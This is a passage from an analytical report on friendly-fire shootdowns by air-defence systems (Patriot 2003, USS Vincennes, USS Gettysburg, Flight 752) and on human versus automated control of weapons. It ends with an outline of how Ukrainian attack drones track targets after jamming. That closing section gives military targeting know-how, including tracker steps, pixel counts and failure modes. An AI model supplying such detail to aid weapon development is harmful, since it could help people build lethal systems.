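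On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators at all three places more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

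Hawley's account differs in two ways. He attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. There was no ballistic missile there, so when the interceptor switched on its seeker, it found White's jet, which happened to be nearby. He also says that nobody at the command centre meant to fire. The tactical director, the officer running the battle there, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready as a precaution. He had forgotten, or did not know, that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

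In *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) also says that an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch. Riggs had travelled with the battalion until shortly before the accident and relied on unnamed sources for what happened that night. His account and Hawley's explain how the launch happened, which Central Command's summary hardly does. But Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, and the Defense Science Board says that the data from these incidents are often not enough to establish the exact causes.

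Which checks could have helped the crew depends on which account is right. According to Riggs, an operator could press a tab to see whether an object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had looked. If the radars were tracking the jet itself, its speed should have exposed the mistake. If interference had created the track, the displayed speed might have looked plausible. The display also showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position, but the software had calculated both from the same track. Independent evidence could only have come from outside the Patriot radars, and the Defense Science Board found that Patriot was poorly connected to the Navy's Aegis ships and to AWACS, the Air Force's flying radar stations.

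None of these accounts reports an IFF query to White's aircraft, but the board says Mode 4 performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises.

They also do not give an exact time for the decision, only "seconds". Americans for Responsible Innovation gave a figure of less than 10 seconds for one of the 2003 accidents. This could fit the F/A-18, but it conflicts with the one minute that the RAF board found for the Tornado.

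About 100 miles further south, the crew of another battery saw the label for White's companion on their display change from unknown object to ballistic missile. They had an order to launch, but they were further from the front and had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire. A day later, the battery that had shot down White displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and let the tracks pass. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

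The first of these episodes is the closest to a controlled comparison in this affair, because it involved the same system, the same night and the same false label, but more time. However, the account relies on unnamed sources, and some of what Riggs heard was inaccurate. He reports that the Tornado appeared on the radar as a cruise missile, which the RAF board's findings contradict.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, which an operator can still do. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided against punishing anyone.

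### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Real missiles were so rare over Iraq in 2003 that even a very accurate system could have given mostly false alarms. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives the same figures.

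Suppose the system recognises every missile but mistakes one sortie in a thousand, or 0.1 per cent, for a missile. It then produces 41 false alarms beside nine true ones, and only 18 per cent of its alarms are right. (That this equals the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft is a coincidence.)

The nine missiles are the ones Patriot units fired at. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that the units let six other missiles go because of where those missiles were going to land. Those six should also have appeared as missiles, so the last column of the table includes them.

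| Sorties mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right, with 9 missiles | With 15 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% | 79% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 90% | 94% |

The error rates are assumptions, and counting by sortie is a simplification. The Defense Science Board notes that with about 60 Patriot units deployed, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. If there were two million and the system misidentified one in 100,000, it would produce 20 false alarms. But many flights may never have come within range of a battery. Riggs described hundreds of false missile tracks, many of which corresponded to no aircraft.

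The same arithmetic shows why the agreement between the two batteries near Karbala was so misleading. If each battery had an error rate of one in a thousand and their errors were independent, the second would repeat only one in a thousand of the first's false alarms. The 41 false alarms would fall to 0.04, and an alarm from both batteries would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But batteries running the same software in the same radar interference could easily make the same mistake. If the second repeated half of the first's false alarms, about 20 would remain, and an alarm from both would be right only about 30 per cent of the time.

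Firing can be justified even when most alarms are false. If 18 per cent of alarms are right, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when missing a missile is more than about four and a half times as bad as downing a friendly aircraft. The crews expected chemical warheads, and the first Iraqi missile that Patriot intercepted was threatening a camp with 4,000 soldiers. With no time to check, the crews might reasonably have fired at something that was probably harmless. A quick check that ruled out nine out of ten false alarms without dismissing any real missile would raise the share of true alarms among those remaining from 18 to 69 per cent.

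A crew's estimate on a particular night should also differ from the 30-day average. Riggs was present when intelligence officers predicted heavy missile attacks in the area where White later died. Crews who heard that briefing had some reason to think an alarm was more credible than the average implied, but nobody had given them a comparable estimate of how often the system was wrong.

### Why the crews trusted the system

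Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army laboratory's study of the two accidents. He thinks the trouble began decades earlier, when engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley calls the logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous objects. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

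In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for Patriot crews to control every step, so the crews switched the system to automatic mode. They believed they had succeeded, although the physicist Theodore Postol disputed the results before Congress. The Army came to rely on automatic mode, then cut individual training and staffed crews with less experienced people. Operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified objects, but Hawley, who had warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, found that this information reached neither the training nor the crews' procedures.

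In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley argued that automation supervised by poorly trained operators can amount to "a de facto fully automated system". An operator who wants to overrule the system's identification of a target has to suspect that it is wrong, know which display would show this, understand that display and act before the launch. Someone who has only practised routine drills may not suspect an error, and the machine's mistakes then go uncorrected even though the operator has the power to veto them. The Army's board of inquiry decided that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

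Long quiet periods made the work harder. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Several bodies reached similar conclusions, but they examined the same few accidents and shared some of the evidence. The RAF board criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board found the operating procedures largely automatic and poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. Crews from the same Army, who had learned the same trust in the system, also made the nine successful interceptions, so trust alone can't explain why two engagements went wrong. Nobody has compared these crews with better-trained ones facing the same tracks.

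By 2017 Hawley no longer knew what training would be adequate for supervising such a system, because people are so poor at watching for rare failures. If he is right, even a well-trained crew might approve whatever the machine proposed. The experiment with West Point cadets is some evidence that training helps, but it did not test how well they watched for rare failures.

Some Patriot crews lacked information as well as expertise. A unit in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but word of them did not reach Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an internal Army report that Riggs obtained. Riggs himself saw soldiers in Kuwait come close to firing at an F-18 before an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and told them not to shoot. The soldiers' officers reported the false tracks to higher command every day. Raytheon's trainer couldn't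 reproduce the fault for practice. Even a skilled operator would have struggled without knowing what the fault looked like, and White's father complained that no one had warned the pilots either.

The Air Force first responded to White's death by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the war. By luck, there were no more missiles to stop. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator to consent to each engagement, putting the human in the loop rather than on the loop. The Army also improved the batteries' communications and changed their training to include misclassified tracks. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed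 from the test script.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

If the crews' trust came from the Army's habits rather than from the machine, another service might use similar technology differently. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis on this point. The two systems give their crews almost the same choices, from identifying tracks by hand to firing automatically.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying each track, and they could do this by hand even when an automatic mode was on. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the system, while the Navy built in a bias towards the human.

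This account describes the two sets of rules convincingly and shows that a weapon's technical modes do not determine how much people rely on it, but it does not show that the Navy's way is safer. The Patriot crews of 2003 were defending against ballistic missiles beneath thousands of friendly flights, while Aegis crews worked at sea with different traffic and threats. A fair comparison would need the number of false alarms and engagements in each service, which Kahn and colleagues do not have. A comparison by deaths would not favour the Navy, because the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes killed nearly 300 people when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

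The manual tells sailors who get no IFF reply to send aircraft to look at the contact, but if time is short and the correct reply still hasn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A rule like that would also have classed the Tornado as an enemy.

In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that someone had falsely identified a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship cruise missile, and that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." A second jet narrowly escaped. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that many problems contributed, some of them systemic. One more accident cannot settle which service is safer,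 but it weakens any claim that emphasizing human decisions prevents this kind of mistake. A simulator experiment could test the claim properly by giving crews the same system and tracks and randomly assigning them to Army or Navy procedures.

### Misreadings, early orders and broken parts

Three older accidents often appear alongside the Patriot shootdowns in discussions of autonomous weapons, but they had different causes.

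In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack on ships off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of reflective strips that create false radar targets. By the usual account, the Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired on the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. The gun was in working order but mistook the chaff for a target, the same error chaff is meant to cause in enemy missiles.

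In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Pacific, using a target towed by a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft. The gun locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators blamed an officer for giving the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the area the gun could engage. Either better target recognition or a later order to fire would have prevented the accident.

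The worst of the three accidents happened in South Africa in October 2007, when a computer-assisted anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise and killed nine soldiers. Early news reports suggested a software fault, but the official inquiry found a mechanical failure caused by a small broken pin. If that is right, the gun did not mistake the soldiers for a target, and the accident is not evidence about target recognition, although it often appears in lists of autonomous weapons that went wrong. A physical stop that kept the barrels from turning towards people would have helped more than a better classifier.

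Early reports can also assign the wrong cause. When the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, a phrase that could suggest an automatic missile battery. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter jet was believed to be responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

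In the third friendly-fire incident involving the Patriot air defense system in 2003, a US Air Force F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. No one was hurt.

### Near misses that nobody counts

A shootdown leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry, but when a crew correctly rejects a false alarm, there may be nothing to investigate. The public knows of the Patriot crews that held fire in 2003 mainly because a television reporter had spent time with their battalion. The U.S. Army statement of December 2004 reports nine missiles destroyed and two aircraft lost, but doesn't mention the false tracks. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its study, and the full version is classified.

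Successful engagements also receive less scrutiny. The Army said all nine interceptions destroyed their targets, while the board considered eight confirmed and the ninth probable.

These gaps make it impossible to calculate how often people correct the machine. Suppose Patriot produced 41 false alarms that could have led to a launch, and crews stopped all but two. Human supervision would have worked 95 per cent of the time, but only half the time if there were four such alarms and crews stopped two. The public record would be the same in both cases: nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. Researchers could distinguish between such cases using the register of failures and near misses in the Senate's draft defence bill, provided crews also had to report the false alarms they rejected.

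## Accidents in which people misread the data under time pressure

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who had to notice that a machine was wrong, the Vincennes crew had an Aegis system that accurately tracked the airliner's height, speed and course from take-off to impact. The crew still called the aircraft an F-14, passed on false reports about it and decided to fire.

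### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

That morning Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting small Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The airliner, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late, at 10.17 a.m. Iranian time, from Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

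| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Height and speed on the tapes | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | 47 | Climbing from the runway | Labelled it "unknown – assumed enemy" |
| 10.19 | 40 | 4,000 ft, 303 knots | Sent the first radio warning |
| 10.20 | 34 | 6,160 ft, 334 knots | Reported an F-14 |
| 10.21 | 29 | 7,000 ft, 353 knots | Planned to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer suggested an airliner |
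| 10.22 | 20 | 10,000 ft, 360 knots | Held fire and warned it again |
| 10.23 | 16 | 11,230 ft, 371 knots | Reported that it was descending; the captain decided to fire |
| 10.24 | 10 | 12,950 ft, 385 knots | Launched two missiles, which hit it 8 miles away |

Captain Will Rogers first heard of the aircraft about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats had most of his attention until then. One of the ship's guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell off the consoles in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew follow and direct a battle.

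Rogers had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Iranian fighters had also taken off during a sea battle in the same area in April. The aircraft didn't answer the ship's warnings and kept coming towards it. It was three or four miles from the centre of the air route, where airliners normally flew. His crew also told him, wrongly, that the aircraft was sending a military IFF code and descending.

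### What Aegis displayed and what the crew inferred

The investigation does not support the conclusion that Aegis had identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the findings that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The system did record the code 6760 in Mode III, the IFF mode that airliners use, but military aircraft can send Mode III too, and Iranian ones had done so, sometimes while following civil air routes.

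The military code appeared on one operator's separate IFF display, which accepted replies only from a chosen distance. He had to adjust that distance by hand as an aircraft approached, but after selecting the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, he left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The display then showed Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions.

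The operator attached the code to the airliner, which the Aegis software never did, and announced an F-14. A colleague then labeled the aircraft an F-14 on one of the large screens. The tactical information coordinator recalled querying the aircraft again after this report and receiving only the Mode III reply, but the result changed nobody's mind.

The same coordinator told his colleagues over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, which at its speed would be a dive of about 32 metres per second. No instrument showed a descent. According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed at about 9 metres per second between 16 and 10 miles, and the readout on his console would have shown its height increasing. The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to examine the discrepancy. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story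 misperceives evidence that contradicts it. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only distances, which were falling, and the others may have heard them as heights.

The error then looked more credible because several sailors recalled a height of 7,800 feet and the ship's own report after the engagement gave that figure. The tapes show the airliner at 7,800 feet as it was falling into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the findings with Crowe's first public account, in which the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour.

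The Navy's chief historian offers another explanation for the reported descent. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, after the computer had given the airliner a different number and assigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. Rogers was therefore given accurate information, that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, but it described the jet instead of the airliner.

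The released text of the investigation does not mention this question, and it rules out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between the ships. But it records that two minutes before the launch, a Vincennes operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, although it never exceeded 385 knots before the launch. This fits Cox's version but doesn't prove it.

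When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that they blamed the operators. That blame is only partly fair. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show changes in an aircraft's altitude, so he or his air-defence adviser had to read them from a smaller display. The IFF display did not follow the aircraft the operator had selected. Fogarty recommended reviewing both features, and Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But Crist noted that the adviser could have seen the climb by glancing at the console in front of him. The adviser had accepted the coordinator's reports because he knew his colleagues to be reliable.

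### What another minute might have changed

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. Crist said the last report of a descent may have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted that the F-14 label settled the decision, because without it the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that was assumed hostile, approaching and not answering.

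Anyone programming an automatic weapon would have faced the same choice between rules. If the weapon were set to fire on any aircraft that came within ten miles without identifying itself as friendly, it would have shot down the airliner even with accurate data. If the rule also required a descent or a military code, the weapon would have held fire on the airliner, but also on a real F-14 that stayed high and sent a civilian code.

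The time the crew had to decide depended on which weapon they feared. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within 2 miles of the ship, and when Vincennes fired, the aircraft was still 75 seconds from that point at its current speed. An F-14 with Maverick missiles could have attacked from up to 13 miles, so the ship would already have been in range for almost half a minute. Cox writes that American intelligence thought it was possible to modify an F-14 to carry Mavericks but had no evidence of such a modification.

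Rogers also needed time for his own missiles to work. If he had accepted an interception at 5 kilometres, as in the earlier calculations, he could have waited about another minute. But Crowe wrote that the ship was rapidly approaching a "point of no return" for its missiles, so the real margin may have been shorter.

Checking a height readout takes a few seconds, so even a short delay could have let the crew discover that the reported descent was false. More radio warnings would probably have achieved little. The crew had already sent nine or ten, most of them on a military frequency. The pilot was busy talking to air traffic controllers and probably wasn't listening to the civil emergency frequency. Even if he was, the warnings identified the aircraft by its course and speed, which didn't make clear that they were meant for him. Fogarty recommended adding the aircraft's transponder code.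 A busy airline pilot might well not reply, so the lack of a reply was weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed.

The flight schedule could have helped more. An operator checked it when the aircraft first appeared but did not find Flight 655, which Cox blames on the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and the investigation lists eight F-14 patrols from there in the preceding week. If every day's schedule was similar, about nine civilian flights left for every F-14 patrol. The battle with the gunboats made a fighter more likely than that ratio implies, but an airliner was still a realistic possibility.

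Rogers had also created some of the time pressure himself. His ship was some distance from the gunboats until they fired near his helicopter and he chased them. Cox reports that the chase took the ship into Iranian waters against standing orders, which the Navy at first kept out of the public version of the investigation.

### Two missiles from USS Gettysburg

The instruments themselves were faulty on USS Gettysburg, the Aegis cruiser that shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024. The Navy published its investigation a year later.

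The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December. An hour later the ship lost Link 16, the data link through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, and regained it just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times. The Houthis retaliated earlier than expected with drones and cruise missiles, so commanders kept some of the strike aircraft airborne to defend the ships. Later that night, observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18s were still flying.

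Sailors on Gettysburg labelled these jets "unknown". The War Zone reports that the ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, but that the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. the cruiser fired one missile at each jet. The crew of the first, a tanker coming in to land, ejected before the missile hit. The second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

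The crew of Gettysburg falsely believed that the ship's IFF set worked and that every friendly aircraft had landed, and each belief supported the other. If the set worked, a friendly aircraft should have answered it, and if every friendly aircraft had landed, anything still flying towards the ship was a threat. But when the ship's own equipment is broken, every aircraft appears silent, so a missing reply is not evidence of an attack. A crew that knew about the fault should have ignored the missing replies and looked for other evidence.

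More time would not necessarily have helped. The investigators, quoted by Task & Purpose, found that people on watch across the carrier's group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They lacked what the Navy calls forceful backup, meaning that sailors speak up and insist when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a lack of joint training. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. A call to the carrier could have established which aircraft were still in the air.

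The minutes after the first launch support the investigators' view. The carrier group heard a radio call to stop shooting, but for almost five minutes the officer in charge of its watch gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement. An immediate order might not have stopped the second missile, which left within about a minute of the first, but it would have protected a third jet, which Gettysburg had targeted but did not fire on. The War Zone also reports that some calls to cease fire were ignored or went unheard. At that point, people only had to recognise their mistake and say so, without having to identify an ambiguous track.

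The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain more severely than Rogers. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, and recommended no punishment. The Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available to the captain and concluded that his decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The Navy removed him from command a month after the shootdown.

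Human error was only part of the cause of the accident. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. An automatic weapon connected to the same equipment would have been missing the same replies, but its designers could have programmed it to stop treating a missing reply as a warning sign whenever the IFF set failed a self-test.

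### Flight 752 and the jets over Kuwait

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had not closed its airspace. After three days of denials, the aerospace commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

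Iran's accident investigators later published a timeline in which the operator detected the aircraft about 45 seconds before he fired, so the ten seconds may describe only the last stage of his decision. According to the investigators, he tried to report the aircraft, received no answer and fired without the permission his orders required. He fired a second missile half a minute later.

The investigators also found that the crew had moved their mobile launcher and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by about 107 degrees. An airliner flying north-west therefore appeared to be heading north-east, from a direction in which the crew did not expect civil traffic. More time at the screen would only have given them more wrong bearings, as with the shifted readings in the earlier example of airliners and missiles. Enough time to reach headquarters might have saved the aircraft,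 as might a lock that prevented a launch without a superior's consent. However, the lock would have left the unit defenceless if the attack had been real and communications had failed.

A Canadian government team reviewed the case in 2021 because many of the dead had been travelling to Canada. It found no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner, and thought the operator had probably decided to fire on his own. But it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions in which he fired, and considered their explanation incomplete. The team had no access to the operator or the launcher, so neither the ten-second nor the 45-second figure has been independently confirmed.

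There is much less evidence about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. If reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible are correct, a pilot made the identification. Unlike the crew of a ship or missile battery, a fighter pilot can sometimes fly closer and look, which Fogarty had called the only positive way to tell a friendly or civil aircraft from an attacker. It is unclear whether the Kuwaiti pilot tried this, what his instruments showed or how long he had. No investigation findings appear to be public, so the case adds an example of human error but little evidence about its cause.

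### Heller's objection to the idealised human

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller cites decades of psychological research showing that biases, emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger and uncertainty. Because sensors and software are improving quickly, he believes machines will eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than people do.

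The Vincennes incident closely fits his description of people. The coordinator reported a descent while his console showed a climb, and an experienced adviser passed the report on without checking it. In this case, keeping people in charge of identification did not prevent the error, because they introduced it.

That isn't enough to support his conclusion about machines. He compares people today with the machines he expects in the future, and in the radar tests described earlier, classifiers still did badly in unfamiliar conditions. People may improve too, perhaps with training like that of the West Point cadets, or with a display that would have shown Rogers that the plane was climbing.

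A few disasters also do not show how often people fail. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Two of those aircraft were airliners, and the ships shot down neither.

Heller also disputes that a machine "decides" to kill. In his view, it carries out targeting rules that people wrote beforehand, so he would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". This would move human judgment from the seconds before an attack to the months before deployment, when there is time to think. It would work well where designers can anticipate the conditions, but Patriot's overly broad classification criteria show the risk of setting rules in advance.

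Some of Heller's opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than people. He quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who argued that a person should decide afresh each time whether to kill, even if a machine is more accurate. The accidents are not evidence against that view, which concerns who may kill, but they do weaken the more common argument that human decisions protect civilians because people understand what they see.

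### People who notice what does not fit

Some people understood what they saw on the day Vincennes fired. When the aircraft was about 30 miles away, an officer on the cruiser noticed it climbing slowly, jumped up and said it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors concluded that it was a routine Iranian airliner. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing them.

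David Carlson, the captain of Sides, also judged the aircraft harmless. He had seen no radar emissions from it, and it was not going to pass close to his ship. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its superior radar, had better information. The US Department of Defense investigation reported only that he considered it no threat.

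The crew of Sides had much the same evidence and the same few minutes, but they weren't fighting gunboats. This suggests that attention, and perhaps an early commitment to the belief that the aircraft was an F-14, mattered more than the time available. The case also shows that a second crew can help by forming its own view, provided it passes that view on. Carlson deferred to the more advanced ship, which resembles automation bias, although he was trusting another crew's reading of its equipment rather than a machine's advice.

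Stanislav Petrov's dismissal of the Soviet false alarm in 1983 is the case cited most often in favour of human judgment. By his own account, he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with just five missiles, and he distrusted the new warning system. He also knew that ground-based radars had not confirmed the launch. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50.

Petrov had advantages that few air-defence crews share. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, which left minutes for him to decide and for radar to show that the satellite warning was false. He only had to decide what to report to superiors who could consult other sources, not whether to fire. He doubted the alarm mainly because it did not match what he expected of a real attack, and that expectation came from outside the sensor data. A programmer could write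 a rule that distrusts attacks by only five missiles, but would have to anticipate the case. Petrov's correct decision and the Vincennes accident are also single cases, so neither proves whether people usually notice such things.

Ray Ramos still defends human judgment, despite an accident he describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

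He argues that software calculates probabilities but does not judge. A child crouching at a roadside might be playing, hiding, hurt or burying a bomb, and soldiers infer which from behaviour and context. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace, where there is less to confuse them. The airspace over the Gulf in 1988 was less orderly. Eighteen civil air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, and Iranian fighters sometimes flew along them.

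Everything Ramos was told was consistent, so his experience is not an example of a person noticing contradictory information. His three sources may not have been independent. Snipers and machine-gunners who expected the enemy could both have misread the same movement, much as two Patriot batteries repeated one false track. Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions while a person still made the decision. The AI would have needed data that contradicted the reports, such as a record of where his own troops were.

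Such a warning would have been easier to provide on Vincennes because the ship's computers already held the contradictory evidence. Software could have compared two of the airliner's altitudes, recorded ten seconds apart, and displayed "climbing" next to the F-14 label without having to identify the aircraft.

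## Evidence from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Investigators used data tapes from USS Vincennes to reconstruct what its crew might have known from one minute to the next. Little comparable data is public for the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Most figures for how long people now spend on a target are assertions by commanders, companies and unnamed officers, who want the process to look either fast or reckless.

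### Drones that finish an attack after jamming

Many attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from a camera in the nose. Control often fails in the last few hundred metres, because the defenders' jammers are close and because trees, hills or buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends. Terminal guidance lets the drone fly this last stretch by itself. An attack typically goes like this:

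1. The pilot finds a vehicle in the video and marks it with a box. Some software suggests boxes for the pilot to choose from.
2. The software stores the pattern of pixels inside the box.
3. In each new frame, it searches near the expected position for the patch that matches best. It then updates the stored pattern, because the vehicle looks larger as the drone approaches.
4. The flight controller steers so that the patch stays at the same point in the picture, which keeps the drone on a collision course.
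5. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot loses the picture and can no longer call off the attack. Steps 3 and 4 need no radio, so the drone continues until it hits something.

A person has already chosen the target, as with a homing missile. But once the drone loses its link, software identifies which part of the image is still the target, and nobody can judge whether the attack should still go ahead. If the drone is flying at 20 metres per second and loses its link 300 metres from the target, it flies without human control for 15 seconds. In that time, someone could walk about 20 metres, enough to reach a targeted vehicle from a nearby house.

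The pilot also has to decide how early to mark the target. Waiting risks losing the link first, but a distant target gives the software few pixels to follow. With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, a tank 7 metres long covers only four or five pixels at 500 metres, but about 22 at 100 metres.

In step 3, software that updates its pattern quickly may gradually include parts of a hedge or road and end up following those instead. If it updates slowly, it may lose the vehicle, which looks five times wider at 100 metres than at 500. Smoke or a tree can also hide the vehicle for a second, after which the best match may be the vehicle next to it. A classifier trained to recognise tanks could help the software find the right object again, but it would have the weaknesses in unfamiliar scenes that the recognition tests revealed. If the pilot has marked a decoy, no tracker corrects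 that mistake, and tracking only makes the drone more likely to hit the decoy.

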